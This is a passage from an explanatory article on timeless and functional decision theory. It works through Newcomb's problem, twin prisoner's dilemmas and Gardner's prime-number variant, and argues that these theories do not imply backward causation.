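# Common misconceptions about timeless and functional decision theory

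## What timeless and functional decision theory say

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Decision theorists have long been divided between two theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), are rivals to both. TDT goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), and FDT comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

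TDT and FDT treat a choice as the output of a decision function, a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. A function always returns the same output for the same input, and more than one thing can compute it. For example, an agent's twin may use the same function to decide, and someone predicting her behaviour may use a mental model of it. Both theories tell the agent to choose as if she were determining the function's output everywhere it is computed, not only in her own case.

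This makes no difference to most decisions. When everything correlated with an act is caused by it, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same thing. They give different recommendations when somebody else acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, which is why the literature has so many odd stories about predictors, twins and boxes of money.

### Expected utility and the hypothetical

CDT, EDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome (in the examples below, dollars stand in for it). To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she takes that option, and adds up the results. A ticket with one chance in ten of paying $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. Yudkowsky and Soares write the general rule as

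EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where a is an action, o is an outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, x is whatever the agent has observed, and Σ is the sum over all possible outcomes. The agent takes the action for which the total is highest.

EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in how they interpret the hooked arrow. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical where the agent does a after observing x, and the formula leaves open how she should construct that hypothetical. Under EDT, she pictures the world as she would expect to find it on learning that she had done a. Under CDT, she pictures the world as it now is, with only her act and its effects altered. FDT uses a third method.

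A hypothetical in this sense is a tool for deliberation, not a belief about what is true. A chess player who considers moving her queen pictures it on another square while still knowing where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent makes from her beliefs and throws away once she has chosen. Readers who miss this point will wrongly conclude that FDT agents believe absurd things.

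### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has studied her and put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box. His past predictions were right 99% of the time. He has made his prediction and left, so box B is already either full or empty.

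In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) states some conditions that are usually left unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The participant has ample time to think after the boxes have been filled or left empty, and may change her mind. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Participants care only about the money from this one episode, so nobody takes one box to build a reputation.

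Neal also stresses that the puzzle works without a near-infallible predictor. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, which with these sums means any accuracy above 50.05%. The usual 99% makes the numbers vivid but isn't essential.

### The evidential and causal calculations

EDT tells the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

E(V | ACT = a)

E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average. V is the utility of the outcome, ACT is the variable for the agent's physical action, and the vertical bar means "given that". The agent supposes she has learned that she did a, revises all her other beliefs in the ordinary way, and sees how well off she expects to be.

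Yudkowsky and Soares call their evidential agent Eve. Given that Eve takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled box B. Given that she takes both, there is only a 1% chance that box B is full. Her two sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Eve takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum at this point. That is a slip, and they give $990,000 when they repeat the calculation for FDT.)

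Causal decision theorists object that Eve has mistaken a sign for a lever. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but nobody brings on a storm by pushing the needle down. CDT marks this difference with an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable in a model to a chosen value and updates only what depends on it. To know what depends on what, the agent needs a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. CDT then tells her to maximize

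E(V | do(ACT = a))

which looks almost the same as Eve's formula and gives the opposite advice.

Carl, the causal agent, draws no arrow from his act to the contents of box B, because the predictor has already been and gone. When Carl sets ACT to one value or the other, the probability that box B is full stays where it was. Call it p. His sums are:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000.
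- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 better whatever the probability p that the box is full, so Carl takes both boxes. The predictor easily foresees this, and Carl usually gets $1,000.

### Subjunctive dependence

Under both FDT and CDT, an agent should ignore some correlations between her act and the world, but the theories differ on which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an example about calculators.

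Suppose two calculators of different makes, on opposite sides of the globe, both compute 6288 + 1048. If each works properly, each displays 7336, and someone who reads one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. No signal passes between them. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, and if that sum had a different answer, both would display that answer instead.

This relation is subjunctive dependence. Two things subjunctively depend on a function when both would be different if its output were different, whether or not either causes the other. They don't need a common cause either. All the calculators on Earth share some history, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the two displays would still agree if the second calculator were on the far side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic for themselves.

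Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. Her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the output had been different.

Two things can match by coincidence, without this kind of dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colours match as perfectly as their sums do, but if the Paris calculator had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An agent who reasons about what depends on her choice should treat a good prediction of that choice like the matching sums. She should treat a bodily trait that merely tends to accompany the choice, such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, like the matching colours.

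In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor take the place of the two calculators. The predictor works from a representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes, or perhaps a computer simulation. A good representation gives the same answer as the agent because it represents the function she computes. If the representation is imperfect, the link between the two answers is weaker but still exists, just as a calculator's display is still a good guide to the sum even though a cosmic ray might have corrupted it.

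The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin, alone in a room, must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her act cannot affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent recognizes that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so she asks which conclusion would be best if both reached it. She and her twin therefore cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

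### The functional calculation

FDT keeps the do operator and applies it somewhere else. The agent chooses the a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the probability distribution that represents her beliefs, G is a graph of causal and logical dependence, and x, as before, is what she has observed. The variable FDT(P, G, x) in her model stands for the output of her decision function when P, G and x are its inputs. She sets this variable to a, lets everything that depends on it change, and holds the rest fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

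A calculation that contains a variable for its own result can be dizzying to think about. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can name a quantity without knowing its value, and they cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build structures containing accurate representations of themselves.

Fiona, the functional agent, uses a graph with arrows from her decision function to both her act and the predictor's forecast. When she sets the function's output to one-boxing, she one-boxes and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. When she sets it to two-boxing, that probability becomes 0.01. Her expected payoffs are therefore the same as Eve's, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

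| Theory | What the agent sets in her model | Does the chance of a full box B change? | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Nothing; she conditions on her act as news | Yes, with every correlation | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Her physical act | No | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | Yes, because the forecast depends on that output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

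Fiona knows herself well, so she is almost certain that she will one-box and 99% certain that the million is in the box. She still leaves the other $1,000, because she evaluates two-boxing by imagining her decision function returning a different output, not by holding fixed her belief that the box is full. In that hypothetical, the predictor, who is good at forecasting the output, has left the box empty, so two-boxing would get her only $1,000.

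The picture is strange, since a function cannot return any output other than the one it does return. Such suppositions are called counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory general account of how to reason with them.

The FDT formula also handles observations differently. After seeing x, Eve and Carl add the condition OBS = x to their formulas. Fiona instead treats x as an input to her decision procedure and asks which output would be best for a procedure that receives that input. In some problems, such as a version of Newcomb's with two transparent boxes, this leads her to a choice that neither Eve nor Carl would make.

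According to Soares and Levinstein, FDT tells an agent which action to perform, as its rivals do. It does not advise her on what kind of person to be, or tell an engineer which algorithm to install. The intervention on her algorithm is only a way to work out which action to perform. She asks what would follow if the procedure she is using came to a different conclusion, not how she would fare with another procedure.

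Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer on average. Causal decision theorists say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that Carl did the best he could by taking both boxes, since nobody could change their contents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that choice. Experiments will not settle the dispute because, as Yudkowsky concedes, each theory can be right about the consequences of the act its follower performs, and the theories disagree about what would have followed from the act she did not perform.

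### From TDT to FDT

Yudkowsky built TDT by extending causal graphs with nodes that stand for the results of abstract computations, and he treated the agent's decision as one of these nodes. The procedure returns the output of the agent's own computation on which the universe has the highest expected utility. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, summarizes this as deciding as if one were determining the output of the abstract computation one implements. TDT is already very close to FDT.

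In between, Wei Dai responded to Yudkowsky's early writing on the subject with updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless theory ranks policies, which assign an action to each observation the agent might make, by their value before her observations are taken into account. TDT instead updates on what the agent has seen before calculating. According to LessWrong, this was TDT's basic mistake, and FDT was meant to state what TDT and updateless decision theory share. Yudkowsky and Soares asked Dai to be a co-author, but he declined because their draft leaned on the causal tradition and he had intended his theory to be closer in spirit to EDT.

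The 2017 paper compares actions, as in the formula above. In two footnotes, it states a preference for a version that selects a whole policy and then applies it to what the agent observes. The paper leaves that version out to keep the exposition simple, on the ground that it matters only in certain problems with several agents.

Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented FDT at an epistemology workshop the same year. *The Journal of Philosophy* published their revised paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020. The paper brought FDT into the academic literature but did not lead many academics to adopt the theory.

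### What specialists think of it

Most academic decision theorists reject FDT. No survey seems to have asked them this directly, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers asked about FDT's best-known problem, Newcomb's problem, in which FDT recommends taking one box. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39% of 1,071 respondents leaning towards two boxes and 31% towards one. The gap was much wider among the 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to a LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Those who favoured one box need not accept FDT either, since EDT also recommends it.

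Not all of their reasons are misunderstandings. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he restates the theory with some care before calling several of its recommendations insane. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to understand the disagreement between academic decision theorists and the online community around LessWrong, and he also argues against FDT. Neal, writing in August 2026, defends CDT in every version of Newcomb's problem. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so she could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and CDT would then recommend taking one box.

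A blog essay of the same year, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, says that no academic decision theorists adopt FDT. Its author at first counted Levinstein, then corrected himself. A reply on LessWrong objects that the essay looks for experts only in university departments, and that many accomplished philosophers in AI companies and independent research groups accept some form of the theory. Neither side offers a proper count. The reply may well be right about industry, but that would not affect the essay's claim about academics.

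### Seven misreadings

One can understand FDT perfectly well, then, and still think it wrong. Much of the popular argument about it, however, is aimed at something else:

- Readers take the theories to say that a choice causes the past, so that taking one box somehow puts the million there.
- The word "timeless" leads some to suppose that the theory rests on a physics without time.
- Because FDT and EDT both recommend one box, FDT can look like evidential decision theory under another name.
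- An FDT agent supposedly ignores what she can see, even when the money is in plain view.
- She is also supposed to give in to anyone who threatens her and can predict her.
- Others believe the reverse, that she never gives in to a threat, whatever the odds and the stakes.
- Finally, many assume that the theories apply only where somebody has the agent's source code or runs an exact copy of her.

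## Do the theories say that a choice causes the past?

Neither theory says that a choice causes the past. An agent who follows TDT or FDT leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem because she expects a good predictor to have foreseen her choice. She can expect this and still believe that every cause comes before its effects. The misreading is easy to make, and some people who reject CDT have described their views in ways that encourage it.

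### What backward causation would be

Causes ordinarily come before their effects, as when someone strikes a match and it then lights. In backward causation, the effect would come first. For example, a match would light at noon because someone struck it at one o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) presents this as the idea that the usual order of cause and effect in time is contingent. The entry distinguishes backward causation from time travel, which involves a causal loop.

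A coherent notion of backward causation requires only influencing the past, not changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes changing the past, which would make it different from what it was, from influencing the past, which would help make it what it was. Suppose a prayer said today could cause rain last Tuesday. Then it did rain last Tuesday, and people got wet at the time. The prayer would not have turned a dry Tuesday into a wet one, because Tuesday was never dry.

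In Newcomb's problem, backward causation would mean that the agent's choice to take one box on Friday caused the predictor to put the million in it on Thursday. His knowledge of her choice would come from the choice itself rather than from a forecast. Philosophers discuss choices of this sort in a separate literature. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, and cites the philosopher David Lewis's view that decisions made with it are much harder for decision theory than Newcomb problems.

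Neal notes that Nozick excluded influence backwards in time from the puzzle from the beginning, in 1969. A few later writers have found the idea more attractive. McKay (2004) wondered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might reasonably conclude that her act influences the predictor's earlier one, but decided that this raised too many new problems and examined the possibility of cheating instead. Schmidt (1998) argued that backward causation is the best way to view a highly accurate predictor. Neal answers that Schmidt's own scenario contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense.

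If the choice in Newcomb's problem caused the contents of box B, causal decision theory (CDT) would already recommend taking only that box. Carl, the causal agent, would add an arrow from his act to box B in his causal graph, conclude that one-boxing probably fills it, and take one box. Yudkowsky similarly says that any decision theorist would take only box B if the predictor watched the choice and filled the box afterwards. FDT and CDT give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem because followers of both accept that the choice doesn't cause the contents.

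### Where the impression comes from

This misconception comes partly from the hypotheticals that Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, considers in Newcomb's problem. In them, the contents of box B vary with her choice, although the predictor left long ago. Anyone who reads them as a description of what her choice physically causes will think she believes she can change the past.

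The wording of the FDT paper can encourage this misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory with the question "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" and compare it with CDT's question of which physical act causes the best outcome. "Causes" has its everyday meaning in CDT's question, but in FDT's it has to cover the link between a function's output and a forecast made yesterday. A reader who gives it the everyday meaning there will conclude that the effect came before the cause. The paper's abstract uses the safer word "yield" instead.

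Other people's summaries go further. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical blog essay from 2026, explains the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem with the words "by changing the results of your algorithm, you change their prediction." A reader who accepts decision theories of this family commented that "FDT's framing that you retroactively change the past" is a bad one, taking the framing to be part of the theory.

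The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) opens *Can you control the past?* with the claim that one can "control" events with which one has no causal interaction, including past events, and calls this wild and disorienting. The claim excludes causal interaction, so it doesn't mean that people can cause the past, though a hurried reader may take it that way. Carlsmith argues that CDT is wrong, says he isn't sure what is right, and finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do, so he shouldn't be read as speaking for FDT.

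### The model and the world

In Fiona's model, arrows run from her decision function's output to both the forecast and the act, but none runs from the act to the forecast. When she sets the output to two-boxing, the forecast in her model changes, but the predictor's actual forecast does not. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when Carl alters a variable, he is manipulating a representation in his head, not the object it represents, and the same is true of Fiona. She compares the results of one-boxing and two-boxing in her model, picks the better one and acts.

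They also explicitly deny that Fiona's reasoning appeals to "a belief in retrocausal physics". If she knows modern physics, she will say that information cannot travel backwards in time, and she doesn't think a signal passes between her act and the prediction. She only thinks it foolish to imagine acting differently without also imagining a different output from the function that produces her act, since the predictor is good at working out what that function returns.

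The missing arrow makes a calculable difference. Suppose Fiona's function returns one-boxing, but a muscle spasm makes her grab both boxes. The spasm is unrelated to her decision function, and the predictor didn't know about it. To calculate her expected payoff, she sets only the act to two-boxing and leaves the function's output unchanged. Box B is still 99% likely to be full, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

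| What Fiona sets in her model | Boxes taken | Chance that box B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function's output: one-boxing | One | 99% | $990,000 |
| Function's output: two-boxing | Both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Act only: both boxes, by a spasm | Both | 99% | $991,000 |

The spasm is worth $1,000 to her. An agent who believed that taking both boxes causes box B to have been empty would dread the spasm.

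Causal decision theorists like a test of this kind. Yudkowsky imagines one of them proposing that some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button in the agent's place. The theorist calls this the only proper way to picture a different choice. Fiona and Carl agree about what would happen in such a test, but they disagree about whether deliberately choosing both boxes is like having a spasm.

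The spasm also shows why FDT avoids an old puzzle about backward causation. In 1956 the philosopher Max Black imagined that the magician Houdini predicts the result of a coin toss before anyone tosses the coin. If the toss caused the prediction, someone who had heard the prediction could prevent the toss, leaving the prediction without its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the bilking argument and reviews several ways to resist it. FDT doesn't need any of them. Suppose a friend looks into the back of box B, sees the million, and shoves the agent's hand onto both boxes. The million still has its cause, the predictor's forecast on Thursday, which turned out to be one of his rare mistakes.

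### Twins who choose at the same time

Timing plays no role in the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, and FDT recommends cooperating.

The twins need not be perfect copies. Let r be the probability that they reach the same answer. Under FDT the agent's sums are then:

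- Cooperating: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $0 = r × $1,000,000.
- Defecting: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000.

Cooperating is better whenever r is above 50.05%. When r is 99%, the expected payoff is $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem because the two problems have the same structure, as Lewis showed in 1979. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box.

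The twins can choose at the same instant, so this case gives no reason to say that the agent's choice reaches into the past. In Carlsmith's version, the twins are deterministic computer programs, so far apart that a light signal sent when one chooses would reach the other only after it had chosen too. Each must either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself, which gives the same four payoffs. The two choices always match, even though neither can cause the other.

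The relation is also symmetrical, unlike causation. There is as much reason to say that the agent's choice settles her twin's as to say that her twin's choice settles hers. If this were causation, each choice would cause the other. Yudkowsky says that, unless somebody builds a time machine, it is impossible under known physics for two events to affect each other. When a causal diagram seems to show such a pair, as with inflation and employment in a single year, he says it combines many smaller events that happened at different times.

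If one twin chooses on Monday and the other on Friday, the calculation is the same for both, because no step depends on the date. The Friday twin has no more power over Monday's choice than the Monday twin has over Friday's, since both have the same relation to the function they compute.

A 2026 forum post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, reverses the order of events in Newcomb's problem to make a similar point. The agent commits to a choice, and then the predictor runs his forecasting procedure and fills or empties the box to match the forecast. A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because the forecast is not an effect of her act even though it now comes later. An FDT agent takes one box in either order. The disagreement between the two theories therefore doesn't depend on whether the forecast comes before or after the choice.

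The post then describes a predictor who runs the procedure before the choice, runs it again afterwards, and finally looks at the choice itself. It overstates the case when it claims that a CDT agent cannot model these three steps as giving the same answer, and would sooner believe in time travel than in somebody who can predict her. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that Carl, their CDT agent, can know that a predictor is reliable. He breaks the link between the prediction and his choice only in the hypotheticals he uses to weigh his options.

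### Determining an outcome without changing it

Yudkowsky ends the TDT paper with an argument about the word "change". To say that something has changed is to compare it at two times. An egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight has changed. The contents of box B at noon on Friday cannot change in this sense, because there is only one noon on that Friday. The same is true of noon on a Friday ten years from now. The future will take one value, just as the past did, and no decision can replace that value with another.

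People feel that they change the future. Yudkowsky explains this feeling as a change in their predictions. Someone who dislikes where her life is heading might work to improve it for a year and then expect something better. Her prediction has changed, but both predictions were about the same future, which only ever turns out one way.

Outcomes still come about partly through what people decide. Yudkowsky contrasts our world with one in which an alien author has written a novel and uses hidden machinery to make living people act it out. If a character refuses his part, the machines alter his thoughts or give the part to someone else. In that world, the outcome would be the same whatever anyone decided. We have no evidence of such machinery in our world.

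He therefore proposes that decision theorists keep the word "cause" but say that a decision "determines" an outcome rather than "changes" it. He applies this to the past as well. A person who ate cereal this morning can't change that now, but nobody concludes that her breakfast wasn't up to her.

A version of Newcomb's problem that Martin Gardner described in *Scientific American* in 1974 challenges the proposal. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent gets $1 million if the number is prime, but she cannot find out whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if he foresaw that she would take only box B. Gardner remarks that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nothing we do can change our own decisions either, since a given decision procedure with given inputs has just one output.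 The agent's decision still determines whether she is paid, because the predictor picked the number to fit it.

The distinction between changing and determining the past answers one form of the misreading, in which the million appears in a box that was empty a moment before. But it does not by itself show that the theories avoid backward causation. Philosophers who defend backward causation also deny that anyone can change the past, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and they would readily accept that a later event determines an earlier one. Fiona's model is better evidence, because in it the act has no effect on the forecast.

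### Carlsmith's "control" and Soares's reply

Carlsmith asks his reader to imagine being one of the two distant programs, each in a simulated room with a whiteboard. If the reader wants certain words to appear on the other program's board, he only has to write them on his own, because the copy has the same code and inputs and will write them too. He couldn't make the boards differ even if he were offered ten million dollars to do it. Carlsmith calls this a kind of control, and says that CDT leaves it out.

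Carlsmith extends the idea to the past by imagining a backup. Someone copies the program on Monday, seals the copy away, and lets the original run until it makes its choice on Friday. Monday's code already determines what the copy would choose if someone ran it with Friday's inputs. The original is still free to deliberate on Friday, and whatever it chooses, the copy would choose too. Carlsmith says this does not change Monday's state. He thinks that in a deterministic world we can change neither the past nor the future, but that the kind of control we still have is enough to matter in practice.

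In notes he later sent to Carlsmith, Soares said he thought the apparent magic came from the word "you". Carlsmith had used it for a single body or a single running program, which then seems to act on another one far away. Soares thinks that if the same computation runs in two places and has received the same inputs in both, there is no further fact about which one is "you". He takes the word to cover both, so it is no surprise that two arms go up when you raise an arm.

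Soares added that most predictors copy much less than a whole person. A predictor may not know what someone would draw on a whiteboard but still know that she would take one box, because the part of her that makes that choice is simple. He therefore said that he, with all his memories and quirks, cannot control the past. His decision procedure can control what happens after each of its instances runs. Some instances run earlier than others, so some of what it controls is in the past of a later instance. It cannot control anything that happened before its earliest instance.

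In Newcomb's problem, the agent's reasoning happens twice, and each time it affects only what comes later. On Thursday the predictor works through her reasoning, concludes that she will take one box, and fills it. On Friday she works through the same reasoning and takes only that box.

Carlsmith answered that it would probably still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self and not with a procedure that some distant creature might share. He also suspected that they were partly disagreeing about how to talk, which seems right. Soares's account removes the mystery for anyone who accepts his view of what "you" refers to, but FDT doesn't depend on that view. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they take no position on what computations are, and an agent who thinks of herself as one particular body can do Fiona's calculations just as well.

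### Whether dependence without causation should guide a choice

A critic can grant all this and still think that Fiona chooses badly. Suppose again that a friend can see into the back of box B. Whatever he sees, he knows that taking both boxes will leave Fiona $1,000 richer than taking one, so if she could ask him what to do, he would always tell her to take both. Fiona knows this and takes one box anyway. The critic objects that she let something she cannot affect decide her choice, not that she has a false belief about physics.

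Schwarz grants that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, almost all one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers leave with $1,000. He still calls taking both boxes the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the friend's advice depends on imagining that the act changes while the forecast stays fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 while the true sum stays at 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between forecast and decision, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. Each theory has its own definition of what makes one option better than another in every case, so the friend's argument cannot settle which theory is right.

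Schwarz disputes the comparison in a passage that the blog essay quotes. He says that when a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if Carl took one box, she imagines that Carl's decision function returns one-boxing, not that it returns one thing while his body does another. This is a good reply, because it means she need not imagine anything impossible about the agent. She must still imagine that a reliable predictor got this choice wrong, but that is possible if the predictor is fallible.

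The case for taking the dependence between choices into account is strongest with exact twins. Carlsmith supposes that a CDT agent is 99% sure her copy will defect. She calculates an expected value of $11,000 for defecting and $10,000 for cooperating, so she defects. But if she did cooperate, her copy would too, and she would get $1 million, so she shouldn't expect $10,000 from cooperating. A causal decision theorist can answer that the figure is meant to measure what her own act contributes, not to forecast what she will get.

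An agent who ignores the dependence can also lose money in ways that are harder to explain away. Yudkowsky adds a third button to Newcomb's problem, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full. Suppose the predictor has filled the box on 63 of the last 100 occasions. A causal agent who treats his choice as independent of the forecast will value the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and press the button. But the predictor has very probably foreseen that he would take both boxes and left box B empty, in which case he loses his $100. Yudkowsky concedes that a causal agent who already knows he will take both boxes can avoid this loss, since he will expect an empty box. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites a harder case, published by Oesterheld and Conitzer in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor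 willingly takes a bet that loses money on average.

Anyone who thinks decisions should take this dependence into account needs to explain what it is. With exact copies, it is clear what else would change if the output were different. With a human who predicts well, it is much less clear, and Soares and Levinstein admit that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. The blog essay argues that no such theory is possible. This is a serious objection to FDT, but it concerns dependence between computations, not backward causation.

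Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that has no predictor in it. Someone must raise or lower her hand. She mildly enjoys raising it, but for no stated reason she very strongly wants the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with the laws of nature, to entail that she lowers it. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should lower her hand. Schwarz sets out the causal argument that she should raise it because nothing she does now affects what happened then, so she may as well do what she enjoys.

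FDT seems to favour lowering. Fiona would hold the ancient world fixed and ask what would follow if her decision function returned "lower". Since her body carries out that function, her hand would go down. She and Carl give opposite advice, even though they agree that her choice has no effect on the ancient world.

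## What "timeless" means in the name

In the name of timeless decision theory (TDT), "timeless" most likely refers to the output of a computation, which is not tied to any particular time. An agent can follow the theory and still believe that time is real. Readers may understandably think otherwise, because Yudkowsky does not explain the name in either of the texts that set out the theory, and a year before the first of them he wrote a series of blog posts about physics without time.

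### A name without an explanation

People were discussing the name before they knew what the theory said. Wei Dai opened *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by saying there seemed to be little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT any time soon. Dai later asked him why he hadn't mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since that would have saved people a lot of guessing. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a computation even though one knows which computation it is, as most people have about 123 × 456 before working it out.

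Yudkowsky answered with a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which gives one-sentence and three-sentence versions of the theory, neither of which mentions time.

The 2010 paper doesn't explain the name either. Yudkowsky introduces "timeless" as a label for a type of diagram, so readers have to infer its meaning from how he uses it. A timeless decision diagram is a causal graph with an extra kind of node, which stands for "the fixed output of a fixed computation". This node has no place or time, unlike ordinary nodes, which stand for things that happen somewhere at some time, such as the predictor filling box B on Thursday.

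### Why the graph needs an undated node

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* argues for the extra node using an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose someone knows the exact physical state of both machines at the start but hasn't done the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal graphs, once she knows everything that feeds into the two displays, she should learn nothing more about one from seeing the other. Yet if she hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus calculator does too.

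If someone on Earth instead sealed the same number in two envelopes and sent one to each planet, opening one would also reveal what is in the other. An ordinary graph represents this correlation with a node for an earlier event, the writing of the number. Anyone who knew everything about that event would learn nothing from opening an envelope. But the calculators' displays remain correlated even given complete knowledge of the starting conditions, so no earlier event can be the missing node.

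Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself. People already reason about the product much as they reason about a cause. If two slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, we would treat all three displays as evidence about the true answer. He adds that drawing such a node doesn't require believing in a Platonic realm where computations exist.

The Mars calculator might finish on Monday and the Venus calculator on Friday, but 123 × 456 didn't become 56,088 on any particular day. Soares gives a similar example in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to check whether 1331 is prime. Both results depend on the same arithmetic, but it would be odd to hold the second calculator responsible for the first person's bet.

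TDT treats the agent's decision in the same way. The predictor works out what her decision function returns for given inputs on Thursday, and she works it out on Friday, but the output is not a fact about either day.

### Gardner's prime number

In Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see a number in box B and wins $1 million if it is prime. Whether the number is prime is a fact with no date. Gardner's number is large, but a small one can illustrate the problem. Suppose the slip of paper reads 8,053, and the agent has no way to do the divisions needed to check whether it is prime. It is prime, but to most people it looks much like 8,051, which is 83 × 97.

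The predictor wrote the number on Thursday, and the agent reads it on Friday. If somebody tests it on Saturday, he will discover that it is prime. The predictor chose which number to write, but neither he nor the person who tests it makes it prime.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the arithmetic is the same as in the original problem, except that a prime number takes the place of the full box. So an agent who follows TDT or FDT takes one box, and Carl, the causal agent, takes both.

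When the TDT agent considers two-boxing, she imagines that the predictor wrote a different, composite number, not that 8,053 acquires a factor. In her graph, arrows run from her decision function's output to the forecast and from the forecast to the choice of number, but no arrow runs to whether 8,053 is prime. She can't tell primes from composites by looking, so seeing the number gives her no evidence about whether she will be paid. If she could tell, she would know what the box was worth and would face the harder problem with two transparent boxes.

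Her hypothetical is still a counterpossible, because it gives her decision function an output that it does not have. But that problem is equally hard whether or not time is real.

### The posts on timeless physics

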